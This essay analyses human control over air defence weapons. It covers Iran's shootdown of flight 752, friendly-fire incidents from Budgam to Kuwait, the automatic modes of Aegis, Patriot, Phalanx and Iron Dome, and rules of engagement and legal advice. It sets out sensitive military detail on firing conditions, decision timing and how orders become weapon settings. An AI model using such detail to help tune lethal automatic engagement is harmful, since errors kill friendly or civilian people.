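The Government of Canada's investigators found nothing to contradict the claim that the operator fired without approval. They thought it likely that Iran had delegated authority to fire to a lower level than usual that night, but very unlikely that the operator was authorized to decide alone. They could not confirm that anyone sent the message. They also questioned the account of the launcher's move, because a launcher that drives such a short distance does not normally need realigning. Even a misaligned launcher should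 have shown the target's speed and climb correctly, and a climbing airliner does not behave like an incoming cruise missile.

Their main criticism was of the command above the launcher. Nine airliners had left the airport that morning before flight 752, four of them after the reported move. If the launcher was misaligned, those four would also have appeared in the wrong place, and a headquarters comparing its own picture with the operator's reports should have noticed. Iran's final report does not explain why headquarters did not notice, because it treats the military's conduct as outside its remit.

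Canada was not a neutral party, since it lost 55 citizens. It also relied partly on classified material and had no access to the crew or the launcher's recorders. But anyone can check that the Iranian account omits the command's role, and that omission matters more here than the exact angle of the misalignment.

### Whether the required permission was a control

Iranian investigators described the need for an order as "another error prevention layer". This layer could catch the operator's mistake only if the operator, who had already made it, chose to wait for approval. As far as the published accounts show, nothing in the launcher prevented the operator from firing without it. The coordination centre had the authority to order a launch, and the military had the flight's details because it had just cleared the departure, but on Iran's account nobody at the centre knew that the operator needed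 a decision.

The rule may have worked several times earlier that night, with the launcher just as badly aligned. The Canadian investigators thought it very likely that the crew and its command had spoken several times about earlier departures. No one has published the recordings, so this is an inference, but people usually follow such rules until they are frightened and lose contact with command. A senior Revolutionary Guards general said the operator had ten seconds to decide. A rule against firing is weakest during those ten seconds, when the operator believes that a cruise missile is approaching, although that is when the crew most needs it.

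A physical lock could stop a launcher from firing without a signal from headquarters. Nuclear weapons have had such locks for decades. Few armies would accept one on a short-range air defence launcher, because an enemy could disarm it by jamming the signal, and crews know that attackers target air defences first. This objection is much weaker beside an airport that the government has chosen to keep open than on a battlefield. Simpler measures also avoid relying on the operator to wait. The Government of Canada notes that some countries with older launchers mark civilian air lanes on the radar display by hand and verify them with headquarters. Iran could also have closed the airspace, which would have protected airliners from the operator's mistake.

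Like a speed limit, the permission requirement shaped behaviour most of the time and gave a court grounds to punish violations afterwards. But it could not stop the one launch it was needed to prevent, and officials who had relied on it to keep airliners safe should have known it had this limitation.

In April 2023 a military court in Tehran convicted ten people, none of whom it named. The launcher's commander received the longest sentence, which news reports gave as 10 or 13 years, and the other nine received between one and three years. Many of the victims' families rejected the trial as a way of shielding senior officials. That July, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain took Iran to the International Court of Justice, alleging among other things that it had not prosecuted the case fairly and transparently. The convictions show that Iran treated firing without permission as a crime, but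 they reveal little about who decided to put a launcher on high alert next to a working airport.

### Budgam and the frigate *Hessen*

On February 27, 2019, while Indian and Pakistani jets were fighting nearby, a missile crew at India's Srinagar air base shot down an Indian Mi-17 helicopter at Budgam in Kashmir, about ten minutes after it had taken off from the same base. All six airmen aboard and a civilian on the ground died. The order to fire came from the base's command, whereas in Iran an operator fired without authority. The head of the Indian air force later called the shootdown a big mistake.

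An air force inquiry found that the helicopter's IFF transponder was switched off and that communication between ground staff and the crew had serious gaps. Staff at the base had just seen their own helicopter leave and should have been able to identify it without a transponder, but that information did not reach the people deciding whether to fire. In this case the military pursued not only the launcher crew but also someone senior enough to have fixed the procedures. In 2023 a court martial recommended dismissing the base's former chief operations officer, a group captain. The sentence needed confirmation from higher up, and the officer had already challenged the case in the civil courts.

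In February 2024, the German frigate *Hessen* was protecting merchant ships from Houthi attacks in the Red Sea when it detected a drone that gave no IFF reply. According to Germany's defence ministry, the crew asked allied forces in the area whether the drone was theirs, and nobody claimed it. The *Hessen* fired two missiles. The drone turned out to be an American Reaper, apparently on a separate mission whose flights the US had not reported to the European force.

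As far as the public record shows, the captain had the authority to fire and made a reasonable attempt to identify the Reaper first. The check failed because the command that could have identified it was outside the group the ship could ask. The Reaper escaped because both missiles malfunctioned. No safeguard prevented a hit, so the case should count as a failure of identification. It is also a rare example of a near miss that a government has acknowledged.

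### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Early reports can put an incident in the wrong category. On March 2, 2026, local time, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced the same day in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the fighters down by mistake, and many readers naturally pictured a missile battery.

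Two days later the Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had fired three missiles and hit all three aircraft. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible...* (2026) could not confirm the story but found it plausible, because the visible damage and the survival of every crew member suggested missiles with small warheads, fired from behind. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that sources also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Both sets of anonymous sources may have seen the same early report, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

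The official statement may have been correct. In military usage, air defences include fighters, and a weapons control status applies to pilots as well as missile crews. But the incident probably does not belong in a list of errors by ground-based batteries.

No final findings appear to be public as of early December 2026. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that Congressional Research Service data list the three jets as friendly-fire losses, but this classification does not establish the cause. If a pilot did fire, it is still unclear from the published accounts who had declared the F-15Es hostile, whether a controller cleared the shots, and what status the pilot was flying under. The same questions apply to a US F-16 whose pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4. Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft",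 as quoted in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026), which could mean a wrong identification, an unauthorized shot or both.

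## Authority to switch air defence into automatic engagement

The launcher operator near Tehran and the commanders at Srinagar each decided to fire at a particular track. In automatic mode, nobody has to make that decision, because whoever selected the mode has already allowed the weapon to fire at anything that meets certain conditions.

Mode authority is the power to switch a weapon between manual, semi-automatic and automatic engagement. It differs from engagement authority mainly in what the officer can know when deciding. An officer who orders fire at a track can check its speed, height and course, but selecting automatic mode means deciding about tracks that may appear hours later.

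### How the two kinds of authority overlap

Suppose a ship's captain reserves the decision to fire at aircraft but lets the watch officer choose equipment modes. The watch officer selects automatic mode because of a missile warning, and the weapon then fires at an aircraft. The watch officer never ordered that shot, but switching to automatic mode removed the captain's control over the decision to fire. An obvious remedy is to let only people with authority to engage a type of target select automatic mode against it.

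*Battle Orders*, an undated US Navy course slide in the Federation of American Scientists' online archive, tells captains to cover "equipment mode selection" in their written orders. It also asks how much latitude to release weapons they will give the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf. *Battle Group Operations*, another slide from the same course and archive, states that no weapon can fire from weapon postures 3, 2 or 1, which are graded states of readiness. Operators must first move the system into "a more tactical mode". A captain can therefore keep control of several steps before automatic fire.

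Automatic mode can also allow fire that the weapons control status forbids. The Phalanx gun, which many warships carry as their last defence against missiles, does not use IFF and fires based on how an object moves. In automatic mode it is therefore more permissive than weapons free, which protects tracks identified as friendly. A ship can be at weapons tight while its Phalanx would fire at a friendly aircraft whose movement met the gun's firing criteria.

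### Modes of Aegis, Patriot, Phalanx and Iron Dome

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, reports that such systems generally have a manual and an automatic mode. Many also have semi-automatic settings, in which the computer prepares the engagement and waits for a person to approve it.

Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missile launchers. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* describes it as a total weapon system "from detection to kill" that can track more than 100 targets. Its crew controls automation through doctrine statements, which are if-then rules written before an attack. Under one such rule, with numbers invented for illustration, the system might engage any track that is closing on the ship, flying below 50 metres, moving faster than 250 metres a second and giving no friendly reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF)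 signal. Under another, it might only label such a track or alert an operator.

Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described four Aegis settings in his book *Army of None* (2018). In Manual, people carry out the engagement. In Semi-Auto, the system works out how to hit the target, but a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the steps but still requires a person to act before launch. Auto-Special is the only setting in which the system fires without further approval. It fires at any track that matches an active statement, though the crew can still intervene.

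The quality of the statements matters as much as the setting, and writing good ones requires knowing how the system behaves. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a U.S. Department of Defense specification for ships' combat system manuals, requires the manuals to include information that crews can use to develop "ship doctrine". The manuals must also describe what the system can and cannot do in manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation.

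Patriot has semi-automatic and automatic engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the targets and recommends a launch, which an operator must approve. In automatic mode, it launches unless an operator intervenes. Crews can set the mode for ballistic missiles separately from the mode for aircraft, so a battery can fire automatically at missiles while an operator decides whether to fire at each aircraft. Separate settings protect a friendly pilot only if the computer classifies the aircraft correctly, and in one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 it misclassified the aircraft.

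Phalanx has automatic and manual modes against air targets, and sailors can operate it from a local or a remote panel, according to *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a US Navy training text. Its software checks whether an object is approaching, whether it could still turn and hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between a minimum and a maximum that the operator can adjust. If the object meets these criteria, the system opens fire at roughly two kilometres in automatic mode, or recommends firing in manual mode. Naval Gazing, a hobbyist's blog, describes a mode in newer versions for firing short bursts at small boats while the search radar keeps looking for missiles, which the system can engage automatically.

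Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, calculates where each rocket will land and does not fire at those heading for open ground. Public accounts differ on whether a soldier approves each launch or the system can fire by itself during heavy salvos. In March 2018, Iron Dome launched about 20 interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza, which the Israeli military attributed to overly sensitive settings. The people who chose those settings therefore had more influence over the launches than the operators on duty.

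| Weapon | Who selects automatic mode | What a person can still stop | What is secret or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | The captain, or an officer acting under the captain's orders | A launch, by deactivating the doctrine statement or blocking all fire; a missile in flight in some cases | The values in real doctrine statements |
| Patriot | The crew, usually on instructions from battalion or higher | A launch; a missile in flight in some cases | The settings and approval rules now in use |
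| Phalanx | The captain, or an officer acting under the captain's orders | The rest of a burst, but not bullets already fired | The current software's exact firing conditions |
| Iron Dome | The Israeli air force, which runs the batteries | A launch, if the operator reacts in time | When batteries may fire without approval of each launch |

An operator's power to stop an engagement is more limited than the table suggests. Phalanx fires 50 to 75 rounds a second, depending on the version, so if an operator needs two seconds to notice a mistake and press stop, the gun has already fired 100 to 150 rounds.

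### How much time a person has

A missile that flies just above the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is close. The distance at which a ship's radar can first see it is roughly

radar horizon in km = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height)

with both heights in metres. For an antenna 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, the result is about 27.6 km. If the ship wants to hit the missile while it is still 5 km away, the missile can cover 22.6 km before then. Part of that time goes to the machinery. Assume that the radar and computer need 10 seconds to establish a track and prepare a launch, and that the interceptor flies for 5 seconds. What remains is the time for human decision.

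| Speed of the attacker | Time to cover 22.6 km | Time left for a human decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s (a slow drone) | 453 seconds | About 7 minutes |
| 300 m/s (just below the speed of sound) | 75 seconds | About 60 seconds |
| 800 m/s (more than twice the speed of sound) | 28 seconds | About 13 seconds |

By Iran's account, the operator who shot down flight 752 fired 43 seconds after detecting the aircraft. A ship's crew could take that long and still fire in time to stop the slower missile, but the faster one would hit the ship before 43 seconds had passed.

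The figures are illustrative and tend to overstate the time available to the crew. They assume a single target, only one attempt at an intercept, and a radar that detects the attacker as soon as it clears the horizon, which is unlikely for a small drone or in rough seas. If forty slow drones arrived together, the crew would have an average of 11 seconds for each, less than for one supersonic missile.

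Raising the radar adds far more decision time than speeding up the crew. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres can detect the same missile from about 235 km away. If the aircraft passes the track to the ship, the crew has more than 12 minutes to decide about the slower missile and about four and a half minutes for the faster one. A navy that wants people to make these decisions can therefore gain time by using aircraft and data links, although both are expensive and an enemy can attack or jam them.

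The time a crew has to decide also depends on which weapon it plans to use. In a chart from the 1991 Gulf War, the Los Angeles Times' *Shielding U.S. Warships* showed US ships firing missiles at attacking aircraft 40 to 60 miles away, five-inch guns at 8 to 13 miles and Phalanx at one mile. A missile at 300 m/s covers the last mile in a little over five seconds, so a crew that relies on Phalanx has to choose the mode before a target comes within the gun's range.

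### The case for automatic mode

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The crew did not expect an attack and had left the ship's Phalanx gun in standby. Both missiles hit, and 37 sailors died. The gun might have failed to stop the missiles even in automatic mode, but in standby it had no chance. Crews have a strong case for using automatic mode when a human decision would come too late.

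The destroyer USS *Gravely* came close to that situation in January 2024. US officials told CNN that American destroyers in the Red Sea had previously intercepted Houthi missiles at eight miles or more (quoted in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*). This time the *Gravely* had to use its Phalanx gun, which brought the missile down. The Pentagon would not discuss how it did so, so it is unclear whether the gun was in automatic mode.

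The case for automatic engagement is stronger in large attacks, which leave even less time for each track. Automatic mode also spares a frightened operator from judging each track with a missile seconds away. Manual control does not rule out mistakes. People decided to fire aboard the *Vincennes* in 1988 and aboard the *Gettysburg* in December 2024, when the ship shot down an American fighter after "a rapid series of missteps" (Marine Corps Times, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025).

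### The case against it

The main objection is that the officer chooses the mode before knowing the facts of any engagement. A supervisor can in theory correct for this by stopping the weapon, but Bode and Watts call that power a "time-restricted veto". They add that semi-automatic mode can amount to the same thing. Approval is a formality if the system works so fast that the operator can only accept its recommendation or let the deadline pass.

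They also argue that automation has moved operators from active control to passive supervision, leaving them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". In their view, an operator who is to have real control over an engagement must understand how the system picks targets and its weaknesses, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. Training is necessary for such control but cannot guarantee it.

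Bode and Watts support a new treaty on autonomous weapons and wrote their report with Drone Wars UK, a campaign group. The cases they describe in detail are also all failures, but the objection about timing does not depend on a failure rate, because the calculation above gives the same result for a crew with a perfect record.

The disagreement is about whether a decision made in advance counts as control. Bode and Watts consider control at the moment of use decisive, while Australia has argued at the UN talks that earlier controls can be enough. Neither view seems right for every use of automatic mode. An officer knows nearly everything that matters when putting a gun in automatic for ten minutes over empty sea with missiles on the way, but not when leaving it in automatic for a week near an airport.

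### Limits that make the choice an informed one

Limits on area, duration and target type narrow what the weapon might meet while nobody is deciding about individual tracks. A simple calculation shows how they combine:

expected wrong engagements = protected aircraft entering the area per hour × hours in automatic × share of those aircraft that meet the firing conditions

Suppose six friendly or civilian aircraft enter the area each hour, and one in a thousand would meet the conditions for automatic engagement. Over 24 hours in automatic mode, the expected number of wrong engagements is 0.14, or about one every seven days. Over half an hour, it is 0.003. If the crew also narrows the arc of fire so that only one of these aircraft enters it each hour, the expected number drops to 0.0005, or one in 2,000 half-hour periods.

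Real officers don't have these numbers, and the share of aircraft that meets the firing conditions can rise sharply in battle, when damaged friendly aircraft return low and fast with broken transponders. Still, an officer who doesn't know the firing conditions, or can't roughly estimate what traffic to expect, is guessing when deciding whether to switch to automatic engagement.

The area limit has to cover everything the shots can reach, including ships and people beyond the target. Crews also need to keep friendly aircraft out of the area or give them routes around it, and the pilots have to know that the weapon is in automatic mode. A time limit works best if the weapon returns to manual mode unless someone renews automatic mode, because a crew that has survived an attack may forget to switch back.

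Drones cause the most trouble for rules based on target type. A rule for sea-skimming missiles can be narrow, because hardly any friendly aircraft flies straight at a warship at 300 m/s, five metres above the waves. A slow drone moves much like a light aircraft or a helicopter, so a rule loose enough to catch it will also catch more of those aircraft. Automatic mode is therefore both less necessary and more dangerous against a single slow drone than against a missile, and the reason to use it against drones is their number.

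### *El Paso* and *Iwo Jima*, 1989

On October 11, 1989, the US Navy cargo ship *El Paso* fired its Phalanx gun at a target drone during an exercise off Virginia. The gun hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell toward the sea. Rounds struck the bridge of the assault ship *Iwo Jima*, killing the ship's navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor.

The second burst suggests that the gun was in automatic mode and that the falling wreck still met its firing conditions, although an operator in manual mode could also have kept firing. It is unclear who had selected the mode and what the Navy changed afterwards.

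In either mode, another ship was in the line of fire. The firing conditions described above do not account for what lies behind the target, so people had to keep the area clear. They failed to do so even though they were not under attack and the exercise's planners could choose where both ships would be.

### *Jarrett* and *Missouri*, 1991

On February 25, 1991, the battleship *Missouri* and three other warships were shelling an Iraqi-held island off Kuwait when Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile, which the British destroyer *Gloucester* shot down. The *Missouri* had launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material that misleads a missile's radar. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* records that the frigate *Jarrett*, two to three miles away, had its Phalanx gun in "automatic engagement mode" and that the gun fired a quick burst at the chaff. The *Missouri*'s former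 executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. One went through the thin plating and crossed a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

The department attributes the burst to a malfunction, "for some reason", and does not explain further. Its account comes from an inquiry into soldiers' and sailors' exposure to depleted uranium ammunition, so investigators had little reason to ask who put the gun in automatic or what the Navy changed as a result. A malfunction could mean a broken part, or software that worked as written but mistook chaff for a missile. A software problem would matter more for authority over the gun's mode, because every other Phalanx would share it and a captain could allow for it by keeping the gun in manual when a nearby ship was about to launch chaff.

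The *Missouri*'s crew kept the ship's own four Phalanxes in standby and switched them to "auto-engage" when the missile was on its way, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*. None of them fired. Waiting for a warning kept the time in automatic short, as a limit on duration is meant to do, but this works only if the warning comes in time, and the *Stark*'s crew got no warning that led them to switch.

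### *Yugiri*, 1996

During an exercise in the Pacific in June 1996, an American A-6E attack aircraft towed a target past the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* for gunnery practice. The ship's Phalanx gun shot down the aircraft instead of the target. Both crew members ejected, and the *Yugiri* rescued them.

Japanese officials at first suspected a mechanical fault and said the gun's programming should have prevented it from hitting the aircraft, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). Four months later, the Japanese inquiry blamed the gunnery officer for ordering fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain for failing to notice the mistake, The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported.

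It is less clear which mode the gun was in than who was to blame. In manual mode, the gunnery officer's order would have fired the gun at a target the crew had chosen. In automatic mode, it would have let the gun fire at the first object that met its conditions, and the aircraft was ahead of the target. The order would have been premature in either mode, but it would have involved the authority to start automatic engagement only if the gun was in automatic mode.

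How much time the officer had depends on the length of the tow cable, which is disputed. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives the aircraft's speed as 340 knots, or about 175 metres a second. US officials said the target was some 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, so it would have passed the ship about 23 seconds later. A Japanese official said the cable was only 100 metres long, which would reduce the gap to about half a second. Waiting for the aircraft to get clear would have been an ordinary task with the longer cable, but nobody could have timed the order safely with the shorter one. In that case, whoever planned the exercise would deserve more of the blame than the gunnery officer.

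Japan temporarily banned live ammunition in exercises, and the inquiry's findings were to lead to disciplinary measures against both officers. Later versions of Phalanx have cameras that let an operator see what the gun is aiming at, which The War Zone notes helps to prevent friendly fire. Naval Gazing traces this upgrade to the threat from small boats after the attack on the USS *Cole* in 2000, so it was not a direct response to the *Yugiri* incident.

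There is no public count of the hours Phalanx guns have spent in each mode, so the three accidents cannot show which mode is more dangerous. Only one happened in combat, and it is the only one in which the mode is certain. In all three, though, the gun hit something friendly whose rough position somebody on the firing side knew or could have known. Making sure the area was clear before the gun was free to fire would have helped more than a better stop button.

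### Drone defence in 2026

The pressure to automate is now greatest in defence against drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a Pentagon memorandum of September 28 that instructs officials to treat delays in counter-drone requests as operational risks. The memorandum is also meant to cut the time needed to approve connecting tested systems to military networks from months to days or weeks. A joint task force will hold common hazard assessments for use in weapon safety reviews.

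The measures Vincent describes concern how quickly units get equipment. They do not give crews new permission to let a system fire automatically. A spokesman for the task force said that counter-drone defence requires "the right training, policies, and permissions" as well as hardware.

If a counter-drone gun arrives within weeks, the base commander has less time to study local hazards before deciding who may switch it into automatic engagement, in which directions and for how long. Bases can share a common assessment of how the gun behaves on a test range instead of each repeating the work, but that assessment does not cover how many helicopters use a particular base, how low they approach or where the nearest houses are.

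## Rules of engagement and legal advice to commanders

An officer with authority to switch a weapon to automatic must still follow the rules of engagement, which are orders from a competent authority on when, where, against whom and how troops may use force. Governments keep most of these rules secret. The best public substitute is the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), which British, Canadian and Australian officers and a retired US Navy lawyer wrote for a training institute in Italy. It lists numbered rules for drafters to choose from, with blanks for the details. Rule 30A, for example, permits attacks on declared hostile forces within an area the drafter specifies. A senior commander can also retain a rule, so that nobody may use it without that commander's approval.

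### Law, rules, status and settings

Four kinds of limit apply to a ship's weapons at once, and people often confuse them.

| Limit | Who sets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | States, through treaties and custom | Never attack civilian aircraft as such |
| Rules of engagement | The government and senior commanders | Attack an aircraft only after identifying it by two separate means |
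| Weapons control status | The air defence commander | Weapons tight |
| Technical setting | The crew | Fire at closing tracks faster than 200 m/s |

Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what the law forbids. The law allows an attack that causes some civilian harm if the harm is not excessive compared with the military gain. As Cole and colleagues explain, a commander may prohibit any attack in which civilian harm is foreseeable. In some countries the rules are binding orders, and in others they are guidance. In either case, a technical setting controls what the weapon does, even if the resulting shot breaks every other limit in the table.

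Countries also start from opposite defaults. Under the Sanremo approach, a commander must assume that any action the rules don't mention is unauthorized, except in self-defence. The Sanremo menu covers land mines, naval mines and warning shots but has no series on automatic engagement, so a captain under Sanremo-style rules who wanted to use automatic fire beyond self-defence would have to request a new rule. US rules let commanders use any lawful weapon or tactic, including automatic fire, unless a superior has restricted it.

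The handbook leaves spare numbers for such additions. In its format, a new rule might permit "automatic engagement of (SPECIFY targets) within (SPECIFY area) for (SPECIFY period)", with a note that the force commander retains it. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Rules of Engagement as Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes more broadly that armed forces use rules of engagement to regulate military AI, since international law has no specific guidance on it. This is practical because commanders can change the rules in days, while a treaty takes years, but they can also loosen the rules just as quickly and in secret.

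### Hostile act and hostile intent

The US standing rules of engagement are an instruction from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, CJCSI 3121.01B, dated June 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released a copy under the Freedom of Information Act with many passages blacked out.

The instruction gives US forces two main grounds for firing. If the proper authority has declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members once they have identified them, whatever those members are doing. Otherwise, troops need to see a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property that it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against them. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, and troops at any level may judge whether force is imminent from the facts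 they know at the time. A crew may therefore fire first if it predicts that force is imminent.

Self-defence allows a crew to fire under any weapons control status, but within limits. Troops should give a warning and a chance to withdraw if time and circumstances permit. They may use no more force than they need, and the right lasts only as long as the hostile act or intent continues. It covers other US forces nearby, but only the president or the defence secretary can extend it to foreign forces, foreign nationals or their property. A unit's commander can limit the right of individual members to fire in their own defence.

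NATO's catalogue of rules of engagement is not public. The previous edition of *AJP-3*, NATO's doctrine for operations, cites the 2003 version, MC 362/1. The 2025 edition, *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations*, cites MC 0362/2, so the alliance appears to have replaced the older version. Published legal accounts describe that older version as a numbered menu that left self-defence to each country's own law. Cole and colleagues point out that some countries connect hostile act and hostile intent with accomplishing a mission, not with self-defence. Two ships in one NATO force could therefore have different permission to fire on the same approaching aircraft.

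Judging hostile intent means judging both capability and intention. Cole and colleagues list possible signs, including a weapon or targeting radar pointed at the ship, an attack profile, and an approach to within weapon release range. They warn that no checklist is conclusive. The Department of Defense gives the same warning, but it redacted its list of signs for aircraft, the part most relevant to automatic fire.

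It did release the list of things to consider before firing at an aircraft in self-defence. The aircraft may be hard to identify, by eye or electronically. It may be civilian, uncrewed or in distress. Its crew may be lost, hijackers may have taken control, or a defector may be trying to reach safety.

### Positive identification

US troops often need positive identification of a target before attacking it. A pocket card for the 2003 invasion of Iraq defined this as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". The definition refers to a person's belief and sets no numerical threshold. In automatic mode, nobody forms a belief about the individual track, so the officer has to be reasonably certain in advance that everything the settings might match will be a legitimate target.

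The Sanremo menu offers more concrete rules for identifying targets. One requires troops to see the target, directly or through binoculars or a periscope. Another lets the drafter require a particular number or combination of methods, such as IFF, thermal imaging, intercepted signals, comparison with flight plans, and analysis of the track's origin and behaviour.

A rule on how targets must be identified can restrict automatic mode without mentioning it. If a commander requires two methods of identification, a Phalanx gun that fires based only on an object's movement would not meet the requirement. The ship could then use the gun's automatic mode only in self-defence, where rules about identifying targets for a mission generally do not apply.

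### From an order to a set of numbers

Suppose a captain has orders to "engage inbound missiles that threaten the ship". A radar can't measure a threat, so someone has to restate the order as conditions a computer can check. The values below are invented.

| Words in the order | Setting |
|---|---|
| "Inbound" | The track is getting closer |
| "Missiles" | Speed of 200 to 1,000 m/s, altitude below 100 m |
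| "That threaten" | Within 30 km, with no valid military IFF reply |
| "The ship" | Predicted to pass within 1 km of the ship |
| Nothing in the order | Bearings from 040 to 140 degrees only, for 30 minutes |

The last row comes from other parts of the rules, or from the captain's own caution. The predicted pass comes from simple geometry, assuming that the track holds its course and the ship moves very little:

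closest approach = distance × sin(angle between the track's course and a direct line to the ship)

At 20 km, a track one degree off the direct line would pass about 350 metres away, which meets the condition, while a track three degrees off would pass about 1,050 metres away, which does not. A small error in measuring the course can therefore decide whether the weapon fires.

Five tracks now appear inside the permitted area, and none gives a military IFF reply.

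| Track | Speed | Altitude | Predicted pass | Does the weapon fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile | 300 m/s | 5 m | 100 m | Yes |
| Friendly jet returning low with a damaged transponder | 220 m/s | 60 m | 300 m | Yes |
| Airliner descending toward an airport | 210 m/s | 6,000 m | 400 m | No, too high |
| Attack drone | 50 m/s | 80 m | 0 m | No, too slow |
| Missile aimed at a merchant ship 3 km away | 300 m/s | 5 m | 3,000 m | No, passes too far away |

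The weapon would shoot at a friendly pilot and fail to respond to two real attacks. The captain can correct either kind of error, but doing so usually produces more errors of the other kind. Lowering the minimum speed to 40 m/s would include the drone, but also helicopters. Some anti-ship missiles dive from high altitude, and if the captain raised the ceiling to include them, the airliner would meet every condition.

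Excluding tracks that give a civilian transponder reply would protect most airliners, but not one whose transponder had failed, and an attacker could imitate the reply.

Widening the permitted pass from 1 km to 3.5 km would cover the merchant ship, but if air traffic were spread evenly, about 3.5 times as many passing aircraft would meet that condition. If the merchant ship were foreign, an American captain would also need authority from the president or the defence secretary to defend it. A crew could widen the pass at a console in seconds without realizing that this changed whom their own ship was defending.

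### What the numbers leave out

The order referred to a threat, whereas the settings describe movement, but this difference matters little for missiles. A missile has no crew that could have lost its way or might change its mind, and its approach toward the ship is already a hostile act, so nobody needs to judge intent. The remaining risk is that the object is not a missile, as when Patriot's classification criteria misled its crews in 2003.

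Much more is lost with a crewed aircraft, because the same flight path can have several explanations. A pilot in distress, for example, may fly straight at a warship because it is the nearest help. Almost none of the factors on the Department of Defense's list correspond to a particular speed or height. A watch officer can test some of the possible explanations, and Cole and colleagues suggest using radio queries, warnings, visual signals and a change in the ship's own course to see whether the aircraft follows. A weapon that fires on movement alone skips these steps unless the crew carries them out before it fires.

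Frightened people also judge intent from a flight profile, and they do it less consistently than a setting does. Officers can examine a setting beforehand, test it against recorded air traffic and correct it, which they cannot do with a watch officer's reaction under attack. This is a good reason to write narrow settings for missiles. The argument is much weaker for aircraft, because the radar data may not contain the information that distinguishes an attacker from a lost pilot.

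Weapon settings can also go out of date when the rules change. US commanders issue changes in numbered messages, and their staffs must make sure that only the latest version is in use. The Department of Defense says staffs should pass on new rules through plain-language versions, pocket cards and special instructions. Its published steps do not include converting the rules into weapon settings or checking the result. A ship's computer could therefore still hold the old settings hours after the ship receives a stricter rule.

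### What the law requires of commanders and their lawyers

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to ensure that legal advisers are available, when necessary, to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on applying the Geneva Conventions and the protocol, and on what to teach troops about them. It does not require a lawyer in every unit or a lawyer's approval for every attack, and it does not oblige commanders to follow the advice. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) counts rules that require legal advice among the legal limits on autonomous weapons.

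Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches by people under their control, and to suppress and report any that occur. Commanders must also ensure that their troops know their obligations, according to their own level of responsibility. A commander who learns that subordinates are about to commit a breach must take steps to stop it. This suggests that a commander who knows an automatic weapon's settings match airliners on a nearby route must change the settings, close the route or switch off the automatic mode.

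The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires legal advisers for commanders. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, reproduced by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), anyone who authorizes the use of such a weapon, directs its use or operates it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. That would include an officer who selects automatic mode and then leaves the console to someone else.

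### A lawyer in an air operations centre

An air operations centre is the headquarters that plans and controls an air campaign. Military lawyers there typically work with the planners who choose future targets and with the officers running current operations. They help draft the rules of engagement, although in US practice the operations staff is in charge of that work. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) tells military lawyers to learn what weapons can and cannot do, because lawyers and operators "must speak the same language". For example, a lawyer cannot give useful advice about switching a gun to automatic without knowing whether it takes account of identification friend or foe (IFF) signals.

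Cole and colleagues include a model checklist for a planned strike. The staff first asks whether the rules permit the attack and whether the target is on a no-strike list. They then ask whether the target contributes to the enemy's military action, whether destroying it would bring a definite advantage, and whether the attack would harm civilians. If it would, they look for a less harmful target, take precautions, consider a warning and decide whether the harm would be excessive. After these steps, the staff must keep watching and reassess if circumstances change.

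Such checks depend on accurate data. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that in 2026 the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The article does not explain what part, if any, lawyers played. A lawyer who relied on the same label could have completed the checklist and still approved the strike.

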